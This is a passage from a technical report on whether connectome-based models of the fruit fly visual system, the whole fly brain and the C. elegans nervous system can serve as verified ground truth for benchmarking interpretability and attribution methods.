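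Theorists proposed ring networks of this kind long before anyone found one in a fly, and the fly's wiring resembles the proposed algorithm unusually closely. The connectome includes the ring, and researchers have recorded from its main cell types during turns. No one has measured the strengths of the synapses, and networks with different patterns of inhibition can all hold a peak. In *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024) used the wiring of the ring's visual inputs to predict what the fly navigates by. The algorithm is clearer than the one for motion detection, but flyvis covers only the optic lobe, so it can't be used to test explanations of the ring.

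### From wiring to flyvis

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built flyvis to find out how much of a circuit's activity they could predict from its wiring and its task. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 cell types, joined by about 1.5 million connections and arranged in 721 columns. Each neuron *i* has a voltage *V* that changes according to one equation:

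*τᵢ* × d*Vᵢ*/d*t* = −*Vᵢ* + *restᵢ* + Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ* max(0, *Vⱼ*) + *stimulusᵢ*

The left side is the neuron's time constant *τ* multiplied by the rate at which its voltage changes. On the right, −*V* and *rest* pull the voltage back towards a resting value. The sum is the input from all connected neurons *j*, each of which contributes only when its voltage is above zero. The last term is the stimulus, which only photoreceptors receive.

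Each weight *w* is the product of three numbers:

weight = sign × synapse count × class factor

The sign is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition. The count comes from the connectome. The class factor represents the strength of a single synapse and is the same for the whole connection class, meaning all synapses from one cell type to another.

For example, an inhibitory class might have connections of 2, 4 and 6 synapses, depending on how far apart the two cells' columns are. Lappalainen and colleagues started each class factor at 0.01 divided by the average synapse count, which in this case is 0.01 / 4 = 0.0025. The six-synapse connection starts with a weight of −1 × 6 × 0.0025 = −0.015, and the two-synapse connection with −0.005. If training raises the factor to 0.01, the weights become −0.06 and −0.02. Training can strengthen or weaken the whole class, or reduce it to zero, but unless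 the factor is zero, the six-synapse connection stays three times as strong as the two-synapse one.

Time constants create the delays that motion detection requires. Suppose a neuron is at its resting voltage of 0.5 when a sending cell with a voltage of 2 begins to inhibit it through the six-synapse connection. The input is −0.06 × 2 = −0.12. Over a time step of 20 milliseconds, a neuron with a time constant of 50 milliseconds changes by 20/50 × −0.12 = −0.048. One with a time constant of 200 milliseconds changes by only 20/200 × −0.12 = −0.012, so it lags behind the neuron with the shorter time constant.

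flyvis has 734 fitted parameters:

| Parameter | Number |
|---|---|
| Time constants, one per cell type | 65 |
| Resting potentials, one per cell type | 65 |
| Class factors, one per connection class | 604 |
| **Total** | **734** |

There are 65 values for 64 cell types because the model counts CT1, a very large cell whose branches work independently, as two types. Without constraints from wiring or cell types, a network of this size would have more than two billion parameters.

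The equation also simplifies the fly in a way that affects the dispute about T4. In flyvis, each input to a cell adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the other inputs are doing. In Groschner and colleagues' account, inhibition divides the excitation, and a model T4 cell cannot do this at its membrane. A flyvis model that detects motion must therefore do so partly by other means, and a correct explanation of the model should not include division at the membrane.

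### How much of the wiring is measured

No single microscope volume available at the time covered the whole motion pathway, so *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* combined two partial volumes containing 1,801 neurons, as its supplement describes. The columns of 830 neurons were annotated by hand, and an algorithm assigned the rest based on their synapses. Where both volumes estimated a connection, the paper used the larger estimate. It dropped connections that averaged less than one synapse, and took the first stage of the pathway, which neither volume covered, from an earlier hand-built model. It then repeated the resulting circuit across the visual field as if every column were identical.

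They also corrected the wiring using published anatomy. The automatic reconstruction had missed much of the offset in Tm9's connections to T5, so they replaced those connections with a smooth pattern centred on the reported column. They rescaled some other inputs to T4 and T5 to match published synapse counts. They inferred the signs of the connections mostly from each cell type's gene expression, but guessed the transmitter for a minority of types that lacked such data.

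Assuming identical columns is also an approximation, because it leaves out differences in the preferred directions of T4 and T5 cells. *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* notes that these directions vary across the visual field, following the pattern of motion that the fly's own movement creates. *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* traces the variation in T4 to the shape of the eye.

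### Training on optic flow

Lappalainen and colleagues trained flyvis to estimate optic flow, which is how fast and in what direction each part of an image is moving. They used 23 sequences from the animated film *Sintel*, for which the true motion at every pixel is known. They converted each frame to greyscale, reduced it to 721 points like those a fly's eye samples, and fed it to the model's photoreceptors.

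A small second network, the decoder, estimated motion from the activity of 34 output cell types. The decoder received activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not compare frames, and any information about direction had to come from the fly network. Gradient descent adjusted the 734 parameters and the decoder's weights to reduce the difference between the estimated and true motion. Training also penalized silent or excessively active cell types.

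Lappalainen and colleagues trained an ensemble of 50 models with the same wiring and task. They report that all 50 started from the same parameter values, but *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026), a later study that uses flyvis, describes them as differing in initialisation. The released files contain only the final parameters, so they can't be used to check which account is correct. Researchers who want an untrained version for comparison have to reconstruct one from the published settings.

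### The comparison with recordings

Lappalainen and colleagues trained their models without recordings of neural activity, so they could use such recordings to test them. They compared the ten models with the lowest task error against results from 26 experimental studies.

Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to darkening. The median response across the ensemble was correct for all 32, and the single best model was correct for 30. This is the most complete match, but training contributed little to it, since models with the real wiring and random parameters were also accurate. When the researchers removed different kinds of information from the model, the predictions stayed accurate as long as the signs of the connections were correct.

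Direction selectivity is a better test of the trained parameters, because the random models did poorly on it. The trained ensemble correctly predicted that T4 responds to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones, and that their main input cells are not selective for direction. Among the 50 models, those with lower task error also had more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs (a correlation of 0.60). However, some models have T4 cells that prefer the wrong direction.

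Lappalainen and colleagues then examined the mechanism in a group of models with low error. In these models, fast excitation and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring position make T4 selective, and its responses to the two directions differ mainly because of the timing of Mi4's inhibition. This agrees with the experimental account. The models also show suppression but no amplification, as in Gruntman and colleagues' voltage recordings, but this second match is weak evidence about the fly because the models' T4 cells can only add up their inputs.

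Some predictions failed or remain unconfirmed. In the best model, Tm4 responds to brief flashes with the wrong sign. The models also predict that T4 cells of the same subtype excite one another strongly enough to increase their response to motion across a wide area, an effect experimenters had largely neglected. Another prediction is that TmY3, a cell type nobody had recorded, is selective for direction without input from T4 or T5. Its preferred direction varies across the ensemble, and in some models it has no preference.

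Lappalainen and colleagues ran a further test on artificial networks, whose activity they could check completely. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, copied only the wiring, and trained new networks with that wiring on the same task. The median correlation between the responses of corresponding neurons was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections were present, and 0.38 when 80% were. When the new networks also used noisy estimates of connection strength, the median correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density. The researchers concluded that sparse wiring, such as the fly's, leaves fewer possible mechanisms for a task.

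### What the reviewers questioned

In the *Peer Review File* published with the study, the first reviewer pointed out that some models estimate optic flow without reproducing the known properties of single neurons. Researchers therefore still need recordings to decide which models are realistic, and they may have none for less-studied circuits. Lappalainen and colleagues agreed that wiring and task are unlikely to identify a unique model, but replied that one measurement, such as T4's preferred direction, can narrow the choice to a small group.

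The second reviewer noted that training improved performance over random parameters only modestly compared with how well an ordinary image network did on the same task. The reviewer also doubted the handwritten-digit experiment. In a sparse network, a neuron's connections identify it, so it makes sense to compare that neuron across two networks. In a dense network, nothing identifies a neuron this way, so two networks could use the same mechanism while neurons in matching positions behave differently. The low correlation for dense wiring may therefore show only that this comparison is unsuitable for dense networks.

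Another reviewer asked which of the disputed mechanisms of motion detection the model supported, since agreement with one of them means little while experts disagree about which is right. The reviewer also asked for simulations of published silencing experiments and a comparison with artificial wiring that had the same general statistics as the fly's. Lappalainen and colleagues added simulated silencing and reported further agreement with experiments. They also tested models in which they replaced particular kinds of connectome data with fitted values. Those tests show that detailed wiring improves the predictions, but they did not include the artificial wiring the reviewer had proposed.

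The later model in *Differential temporal filtering in the fly optic lobe* instead fits 138 parameters directly to recorded responses. Its neurons combine inputs through conductances, which allows inhibition to divide excitation, as in the formula for T4 above. This may make the model closer to the animal, but its match to those recordings is not an independent test, because the recordings determined its parameters.

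### A spiking model of the whole brain

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was not trained. It simulates about 127,400 neurons from the female fly brain, using their measured connections and predicted transmitters. A neuron fires when its voltage rises from the resting value of −52 millivolts to a threshold of −45 millivolts. All neurons have the same electrical properties, taken from earlier models and experiments, and none fires without input. The only free parameter is the strength per synapse, 0.275 millivolts.

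When a neuron fires, the input to each neuron it contacts through 50 excitatory synapses jumps by 50 × 0.275 = 13.75 millivolts. This input fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage responds with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so the voltage rises by only about 2.2 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so several such inputs must arrive close together to make the receiving neuron fire.

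Shiu and colleagues first activated the sugar-sensing neurons in their simulation. This activated MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the feeding tube that a real fly extends in response to sugar. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled connection weights.

Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger the extension. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar, and activating eight of them in the model made MN9 fire. The model was less accurate about which cell types are necessary. Experiments had shown that the fly needs five of the ten, but only three of those five reduced MN9's firing by more than 20% when silenced in the model.

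In a larger test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 cell types in real flies. The model had predicted that activating 11 of them would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. So did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right for 101 types, or 95%, but always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 87%, since only 14 types had any effect. The model's 10 correct positive predictions out of 11 are more impressive than its overall accuracy.

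The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both points. This was unexpected because researchers had thought these neurons helped attract flies to low salt concentrations. The model also predicted that the pathways for sugar and water share many neurons. It identified six cell types whose silencing should reduce the response to water, and experiments in flies confirmed this for five of them.

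Shiu and colleagues also tested the model on grooming. Touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae cause a fly to clean them, and activating these neurons in the model identified the main cell types that earlier work had found. Two groups of these touch neurons contact an important grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Calcium recordings confirmed the model's prediction that only the first group would activate the neuron strongly, though a reader of the wiring diagram could easily have expected both to. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group, but nobody had tested that explanation in flies.

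Of the 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91% were consistent with the experiments. Excluding the screen of 106 cell types, most of which had no effect, the figure was 84%. The failures have plausible biological causes. A neuron that works by reducing the inhibition of another neuron has no effect in the model unless that other neuron is already firing. The neuron Usnea matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model, and further experiments suggested that it acts through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

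### The nerve cord and the body

Feeding was a convenient test because the taste neurons' endings and the motor neurons both lie within the brain map that Shiu and colleagues used. Walking is harder to simulate because its motor neurons are in the nerve cord, outside that map. Modellers can now trace connections from sensory neurons to leg motor neurons using the 2026 maps that cover the brain and nerve cord together.

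Modellers have already begun to work on these parts of the animal. In the nerve cord, they have simulated a walking circuit and pruned it to a much smaller one. They have also attached networks to physical simulations of the fly's body, in one case a network with a worm's wiring. A simulated body makes it possible to study complete behaviours, but it requires details that the connectome doesn't contain, such as how strongly each muscle pulls and how to convert neural activity into joint movements. Researchers have to add these and, as with the decoder in flyvis, check that the additions aren't producing the behaviour themselves.

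### Which facts are independent of the models

Using these circuits as ground truth assumes that researchers know how they work and that they learned this by means other than the method under test. For motion detection and heading, researchers know the main cell types and the outline of the algorithm. The evidence for the second assumption varies from one claim about the circuits to another.

| Statement | Evidence | Independent of the model? |
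|---|---|---|
| T4 responds to bright moving edges and T5 to dark ones | Recordings in flies | Yes |
| Flies need T4 and T5 to turn with a moving pattern | Silencing in flies | Yes |
| Tm9 contacts T5 on one side of the cell | Anatomy | No, the developers built it into flyvis |
| Mi4's timing makes T4 selective | Analysis of flyvis, supported by recordings | Partly |
| T4 cells strengthen one another's responses | Analysis of flyvis | No |
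| TmY3 is selective for direction | Prediction of flyvis | No |
| Ir94e neurons inhibit feeding | Prediction of Shiu and colleagues' model, then experiments in flies | Yes, since the experiments |

Silencing neurons in an animal resembles ablating them in a model, so redundancy can make the results of both misleading. But silencing T4 in a fly is a separate experiment on a separate system, and recordings support its result, so it provides much stronger evidence than applying a second ablation method to the same model.

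The recordings are independent of flyvis because its developers did not train on them, but the anatomy is not independent. If an interpretability method finds that the position of Tm9's input matters for T5 in flyvis, the result may be correct for the model, but it partly recovers a correction that the developers made by hand.

Researchers can use even the independent facts to score a method only on models that reproduce them, which rules out the versions of flyvis with a wrongly tuned T4. They can check a method's explanation of TmY3 by intervening on a model, but they can't compare it with results from the animal until someone records from TmY3 in a fly.

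## The worm: complete wiring, partly known dynamics

The worm has only 302 neurons, biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and they can recognise each neuron from one animal to the next. These features should make it an easier test bed than the fly, but simulations built on the diagram long failed to reproduce the activity of living worms. In 2021 a colour-coded map of the worm's cell types let researchers identify the neurons in whole-brain recordings and compare their activity with the wiring. They found no correlation between the two, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, and an independent team replicated the finding the next year. In September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still described the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

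Biologists know much more about some individual circuits than about the whole network. The best understood is the circuit that makes a worm move away from a light touch.

### The touch-withdrawal circuit

A light touch near the head makes a worm back away, and a touch near the tail makes it move forward. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues identified the cells responsible in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (1985). They used electron micrographs to trace the synapses from six touch-sensing cells, through five pairs of interneurons (neurons that lie between sensory and motor cells), to 69 motor neurons. Then they killed the precursors of selected cells with a laser and observed the animals' behavior. They found two pathways for touch near the head, through the interneurons AVD and AVB, and one pathway for touch near the tail, through PVC.

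Later experiments used light in place of touch. *Microbial Light-Activatable Proton Pumps as Neuronal Inhibitors to Functionally Dissect Neuronal Networks* describes worms whose touch cells contain a light-sensitive channel. Lighting up the second quarter of the body activated the touch cells there and made the worms reverse. In some worms, the command interneurons also contained a light-driven pump that silences neurons. These interneurons, which include AVD, AVB and PVC, drive movement forwards or backwards. Switching the pump on weakened the reversal. The pump was also present in several other cell types, so this experiment supports the role of the command interneurons as a group but does not distinguish their individual roles.

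*Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation* cites studies that established PVC's role in the response to touch near the tail by killing the cell, controlling it with light and imaging its activity. The study itself examines *cfi-1*, a gene that is active in PVC and in some of the motor neurons for forward movement. Worms that lacked the gene's activity only in those motor neurons still responded normally to touch near the tail, but a normal response required the gene's activity in PVC.

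This circuit nearly meets the first two premises for a verified test. Researchers know from several kinds of animal experiment which cells matter. An interpretability method applied to a realistic worm model should find that PVC matters for tail touch and AVD for head touch.

The wiring diagram would not have been enough to identify the circuit, because the touch cells also form synapses with many cells that Chalfie and colleagues thought were probably not involved in movement. The correct circuit also depends on the worm's age. As the worm matures, gap junctions join the three touch cells at the front of the body, and the AVB pathway is added to the AVD pathway.

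Rabinowitch and Schafer (2008) warn that an animal can sometimes compensate for a missing neuron by reorganising the rest of the circuit, so killing a neuron early in development may have no effect even if that neuron belongs to the circuit in a normal adult. Silencing adult cells with light leaves less time for such reorganisation.

A benchmark based on the touch circuit alone would contain only a list of cells and a few facts about which cells matter for which kind of touch. It would not include the strengths of their connections or what each cell computes. An AI agent could also recite the answers from memory, because the circuit is so well known.

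### The signal propagation atlas

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how every neuron in the worm's head affects every other, whatever behaviour those neurons serve. They bred worms whose neurons contain a light-sensitive protein and a glowing calcium sensor like those used in flies. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron with a 0.3- or 0.5-second laser pulse while a microscope recorded the others' activity. The worms were awake but could not move.

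The atlas combines recordings from 113 worms and covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. Randi and colleagues measured some pairs only once and others up to 59 times. They used one statistical test to identify pairs in which the second neuron reliably responded ("functionally connected") and another to identify pairs in which it reliably did not. Many pairs passed neither test and remain undecided. They counted 1,310 pairs, or 6%, as functionally connected, which they regard as a lower bound.

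Functional connections may be indirect, with the signal passing through other neurons between the one stimulated and the one that responds. The shortest wired path between functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps. Stimulating the neuron AVJ produced a clear response in AVD, the touch-circuit interneuron. AVJ has both chemical synapses and gap junctions with AVD, so the wiring and the measurement agree in this case.

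Across the atlas, the agreement was weak. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of directly wired pairs reliably showed no response.

A direct synapse is only one of many routes between two neurons, so Randi and colleagues also ran a simulation that took all the routes into account. It used synapse counts as connection strengths, signs inferred from gene expression, and common assumptions about timing. They stimulated each simulated neuron, scaled all the predictions by the single factor that fitted best, and compared them with the real responses:

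*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect prediction gives an *R*² of 1. Suppose three neurons respond with strengths 0, 0 and 3, and the scaled predictions are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The squared errors add up to 1 + 0.25 + 6.25 = 7.5. Guessing the average response, 1, for every neuron would give 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so *R*² is 1 − 7.5/6 = −0.25. The worm simulation also scored below zero, so it predicted the size of responses worse than a single average would have.

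Randi and colleagues then fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to their measurements, using only connections in the wiring diagram. The agreement improved but was still poor. They acknowledge that wrong assumptions in the simulation could explain part of the mismatch. Such assumptions cannot explain the directly wired pairs that failed to respond, because those were found without a simulation.

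### What the wiring diagram leaves out

Some of the mismatch comes from the signs of the connections. *Neural Interactome*, an interactive simulation of the worm, treats every synapse that uses GABA as inhibitory and every synapse that uses acetylcholine or glutamate as excitatory. In the atlas, however, stimulating the neuron SAAD, which releases acetylcholine, inhibited its target OLL. OLL has a chloride channel that acetylcholine opens. The neurons AFD and AIY have the machinery for AFD to inhibit AIY through glutamate, but the connection is excitatory because AFD also releases a peptide whose excitatory effect outweighs the inhibition. A modeller therefore can't always infer the sign from the sender's transmitter, or even from the transmitter and receptor at one synapse.

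Gap junctions present another difficulty. The current through one is its conductance multiplied by the voltage difference between the two cells:

current from A to B = conductance × (voltage of A − voltage of B)

If a gap junction joins cell A at −30 millivolts to cell B at −50, current flows from A to B, and it reverses if the voltages are swapped. A worm wiring diagram lists gap junctions, unlike the female fly map, but it doesn't give their conductance or the cells' voltages. The touch circuit depends on gap junctions, which join some touch cells to one another and help connect touch cells to the command interneurons.

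Neurons can also signal without a junction by releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that diffuse through the tissue and act on any cell with a matching receptor. To find out how much this matters, Randi and colleagues repeated their measurements in 18 mutant worms with a defect in releasing neuropeptides and certain other transmitters. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly.

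The clearest example is the neuron RID, which has no direct synapses with the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB but produced strong responses in all three when stimulated. The shortest wired routes to them take two or three steps and rely on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes. All three types have receptors for RID's peptides, and their responses were weak or absent in the mutants.

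A wider search found 53 pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants. One pair is the left and right AVD cells, which are central interneurons of the touch circuit. Three of the four connectomes show no wiring between these two, and the fourth shows a very weak gap junction. AVD therefore seems to send signals that a synaptic map omits.

These peptide signals may be far more widespread than synapses. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, mapped some of them, along with signals carried by monoamines such as dopamine and serotonin. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, produced a much fuller map. They started from laboratory tests of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations and kept 92 matches between a peptide gene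 and a receptor gene that were sensitive enough to be biologically plausible. They then drew a connection wherever one neuron expressed the peptide, another expressed the receptor, and the two were close enough for the peptide to reach.

| Network | Share of possible connections present |
|---|---|
| Synapses | 2.5% |
| Monoamines | 2.4% |
| Neuropeptides, within a shared nerve bundle | 34% |
| Neuropeptides, within a shared body region | 44% |

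The worm's 302 neurons form about 91,000 ordered pairs. The more cautious peptide map connects roughly 31,000 of them, and the synaptic map about 2,300. Both maps connect 1,522 of the same pairs, about two thirds of the synaptic connections, so a peptide could also be acting between most pairs of neurons joined by synapses. AVD and the oxygen-sensing neuron PQR share 18 different peptide–receptor matches.

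These peptide connections are possible ones, inferred from which genes each cell expresses, and most haven't been shown to carry signals. In the atlas, only 6% of neuron pairs showed reliable responses through all routes combined. Many of the possible peptide connections may therefore be silent in resting worms, or may adjust a neuron's excitability without making it fire. The strict statistical tests will have missed others. A modeller can use the peptide map to see where a signal might be missing from a simulation, but it doesn't supply the answer to a benchmark question.

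### Differences between individual worms

Most of the worm's wiring is fixed, though researchers often describe all of it that way. *Neural Interactome* cites evidence that more than 75% of connections recur across animals, so a substantial minority may not. The sequence of connectomes described in *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes* came from eight genetically identical worms at various ages between hatching and adulthood, so differences among them reflect both growth and individual variation.

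Activity varies more. In the atlas, the same stimulation did not always produce a response, and the size, timing and even sign of the response could change between trials and animals. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that a worm can learn within a minute-long trial, so a map averaged over trials may miss the changes that produce moment-to-moment behaviour.

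The wiring diagrams also come from different worms than the 113 in the atlas, so some of the mismatch between wiring and activity could arise because a recorded worm lacked a synapse that the mapped worm had. A benchmark can allow for this by measuring how well data from one group of worms predict data from another, since no method should have to do better.

### Models fitted to recordings

Wiring may still be informative even though simulations based on synapse counts failed, because those simulations may have used the wrong connection strengths. A modeller can instead estimate the strengths from recordings. Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, fitted a simulation of the whole nervous system to calcium recordings. When they withheld the activity of some neurons, the model predicted it significantly better with the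 worm's wiring than without that constraint. This tested whether the model could fill in missing activity, which is easier than predicting the effect of stimulating a neuron.

Creamer, Leifer and Pillow took on the harder test in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, first released in 2024. Leifer had also led the work on the atlas. They fitted their model to recordings that included the atlas's stimulations. Leaving out some details, it has the form:

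next activity = *W* × current activity + stimulus + noise

Each entry of *W* is the strength of the connection from one neuron to another, and it must be zero unless the connectome contains a synapse there. Signals can still travel between unconnected neurons through other neurons. If A's connection to B has strength 0.5 and B's connection to C has strength 0.4, one unit of activity in A produces 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in C two steps later.

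Creamer and colleagues stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the results with responses in worms they had not used to fit it. The model's responses matched the measured ones 92% as well as measured responses matched between worms. For instance, if responses in two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.5, the model's correlation with the measured responses would be 0.46. Models with the same number of connections but shuffled wiring did much worse, and allowing connections beyond those in the connectome did not improve the predictions.

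This result and the earlier one can both be correct if synapse counts are a poor guide to connection strength. Randi and colleagues mainly tested whether anatomy predicts responses when strengths are set from synapse counts. Creamer and colleagues tested whether the wiring could produce the observed responses if the strengths were free to vary, and judged their model against how reproducible the data were.

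Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires", but the mutant experiments suggest that RID's effect on URX is an exception. The fitted model can only carry that effect along synapses. A method that traced it to those synapses would describe the model correctly but, on the evidence from the mutants, would not explain how the signal travels in the worm. Creamer accepts that signalling without synapses may be very important for individual connections, and that variation between animals could lead the team to underestimate it. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist outside the team, welcomed the evidence of a causal link between wiring and activity but said the model does not show where the causation comes from. Buelow suggested testing a better-understood part of the connectome, such as the sensory system.

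Other models can be compared with the atlas in a similar way. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* describes a "virtual optogenetics" test, which starts the model from a moment in a real recording, activates the neuron AVE, and measures the effect on AVA relative to a control run. Randi and colleagues had found that stimulating AVE activates AVA in real worms. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) stimulates each of a core set of simulated movement-related neurons in turn and compares the resulting map with the measured one. The simulated map uses the level each neuron settled at while the stimulus was on, whereas the atlas averages activity over the 30 seconds after a short pulse. The comparison can therefore show whether a response has the right sign, but it gives less information about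 whether the size is right.

### The dispute over simulating a worm

OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole animal, combined the wiring with knowledge of the physics of the worm's muscles and swimming. Its design document *DD002* includes a quick check that feeds a simulated network's output to a simple body model and examines the path the body takes. A realistic path is weak evidence that the network works like the worm's. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, praise the project for starting the work but argue that nobody can recover the interactions between neurons from behaviour, or even from ongoing neural activity, because many combinations of neuronal properties produce the same behaviour. In their view, the project always lacked the necessary data.

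They propose to collect it by measuring each neuron's input–output function, meaning how its activity depends on the activity of all the cells that influence it, including those that do so without synapses. The team includes Kording, and the proposal again compares a nervous system with a microprocessor. An engineer who knows the list of transistors and what each one does can simulate the chip.

The plan relies on an automated device that would place ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope. Each neuron would have a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light, so a flash would activate a few random neurons, different in each worm. Haspel and colleagues expect about 80% of worms to have one, two or three such neurons. If the chances are independent across all 302 neurons, the figure is about 72%, with 13% of worms having none, but the plan doesn't depend on the difference. They estimate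 that one setup could process 50,000 worms a year, enough to measure the effects of all of the roughly 90,000 pairwise stimulations.

Measuring pairs matters because the atlas stimulated only one neuron at a time. If a neuron responds only when two of its inputs are active together, stimulating either input alone would show no effect, and a researcher would conclude that neither matters. Measuring pairs would correct this, but finding a rule that involves three inputs would require testing triples, and there are about 4.5 million of them. Haspel and colleagues expect their approach to sample all combinations of presynaptic neurons. This may not be enough, because in the cautious version of the peptide map, a neuron could receive peptide signals from about a hundred others, most of which have no synapse with it.

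The overall layout of the network also supports the sceptics. A study by Dvali and colleagues, described in The Transmitter, grouped neurons by their wiring and separately by their responses to stimulation. Outside the pharynx (the worm's feeding organ), the two groupings did not match. The best-connected neurons were also mostly different in the two networks. Defenders can answer that the same team's fitted model still predicts responses from the wiring, so a network's layout may be a misleading summary of what it can do.

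Haspel and colleagues want a population of simulated worms that respond to any stimulation as a population of real worms would. Even complete success would give researchers only some of what an interpretability benchmark needs, namely measured components and reliable interventions. Jonas and Kording had both for the chip they studied and still couldn't recover how it executed instructions.

### Worm data that could score a method now

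The atlas is the most useful ground truth available. It contains thousands of effects measured by intervening on an animal, independently of any interpretability method or simulation. A researcher could give a method recordings of ordinary worm activity, ask which neurons would respond if a particular one were stimulated, and check the answers against the atlas. The researcher should leave out the undecided pairs, since counting them as unconnected would penalise some correct answers. Overall accuracy could also be misleading, as in Shiu and colleagues' screen, if most of the remaining pairs show no response.

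The choice of reference can change how methods rank. Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, scored several ways of inferring connections from worm recordings, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple correlation scored higher than Granger causality against the wiring (0.576 to 0.548), but Granger causality scored slightly higher against the atlas (0.602 to 0.596). Both references are valid, but the wiring lists contacts between cells, while the atlas lists effects that may have passed through several cells. A method meant to find direct connections shouldn't be penalized for leaving out indirect effects.

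The atlas records responses in immobilised worms of an unusually slow strain. Even when free, these worms move at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Responses during normal movement might differ.

Researchers also have to keep the data for fitting separate from the data for scoring. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) already uses 23,264 measured pairs from the atlas as a fixed standard for judging a connectome-based simulation. But it also uses the atlas to fit the readout that turns the simulation's activity into predicted responses, so some of the agreement may come from the fitting.

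Attribution and circuit-discovery methods analyse a model, so testing them requires a simulated worm as well as the atlas. For example, a researcher could fit a model to data from half of the worms and use one of these methods to estimate how strongly AVJ affects AVD in the model. The researcher could then check the estimate by stimulating AVJ in the model and measuring AVD's response. Comparing that response with the one measured in the other half of the worms would test how well the model matches the animal.

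## Scoring attribution methods against exhaustive interventions

The test suggested for AVJ and AVD, estimating an effect in a model and then measuring it, can also be run on a fly model. Dhawan did this with flyvis, measuring the effect of every connection class in ten of the 50 models, and then checked two attribution methods against the measured effects.

Measuring every component is rarely practical in a language model. The 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a single 1,024-token prompt (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). flyvis has only 604 connection classes, so Dhawan could test them all.

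### Measuring the effects

Dhawan used two clips and read out the motion that flyvis's decoder estimated at the centre of the visual field. In the first clip, a grating (a pattern of bright and dark bars) moves steadily in one direction, and the readout is the estimated motion in that direction. In the second clip, the bars also swap brightness at every step, which makes the pattern appear to move backwards, and the readout is the estimated backward motion. For each connection class, the effect of removing it is:

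effect = (clean output − altered output) / clean output

The clean output comes from the intact model. If removing a class lowers the output from 10 to 8, the class's effect is 0.2. A negative effect means the output rose.

The second readout is weak. In six of the ten models it is at most about 2% of the first, and its lowest value is 0.0147. Because each effect is divided by the clean output, a drop of 0.01 from that value gives an effect of 0.68, while the same drop from the first readout's lowest value, 3.4, gives 0.003. The division doesn't change the order of the effects within a model, but it makes their sizes unstable when the output is small, so results for the second readout deserve less trust.

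Repeated runs on a graphics processor give slightly different numbers, so Dhawan measured everything three times and used the medians. The sets of 20 and 40 classes with the largest effects were the same in every run, but the order of the smallest effects was unreliable.

These effects are ground truth about the model, which is enough to score an attribution method. They apply to whole classes of connections and can't be assigned to individual synapses.

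### What replaces the removed signal

Removing a connection leaves a gap in the input of the receiving cells, and the experimenter has to decide what to put there. Dhawan compared four choices:

- **Zero:** the receiving cells get nothing.
- **Same-stimulus mean:** they get the connection's average current during the test clip itself.
- **Held-out mean:** they get its average current over six other clips, in which gratings move in three other directions.
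- **Counterfactual:** they get the current from the clip used for the other readout, frame by frame.

Suppose the output is the sum of two currents. The first is 5 on every clip. The second is 2 on the test clip, 1 on the clip for the other readout, and 0 on average over the held-out clips. The clean output is 5 + 2 = 7.

| Replacement | Effect of removing the constant current | Effect of removing the varying current |
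|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5/7 | 2/7 |
| Held-out mean | 0 | 2/7 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 1/7 |
| Same-stimulus mean | 0 | 0 |

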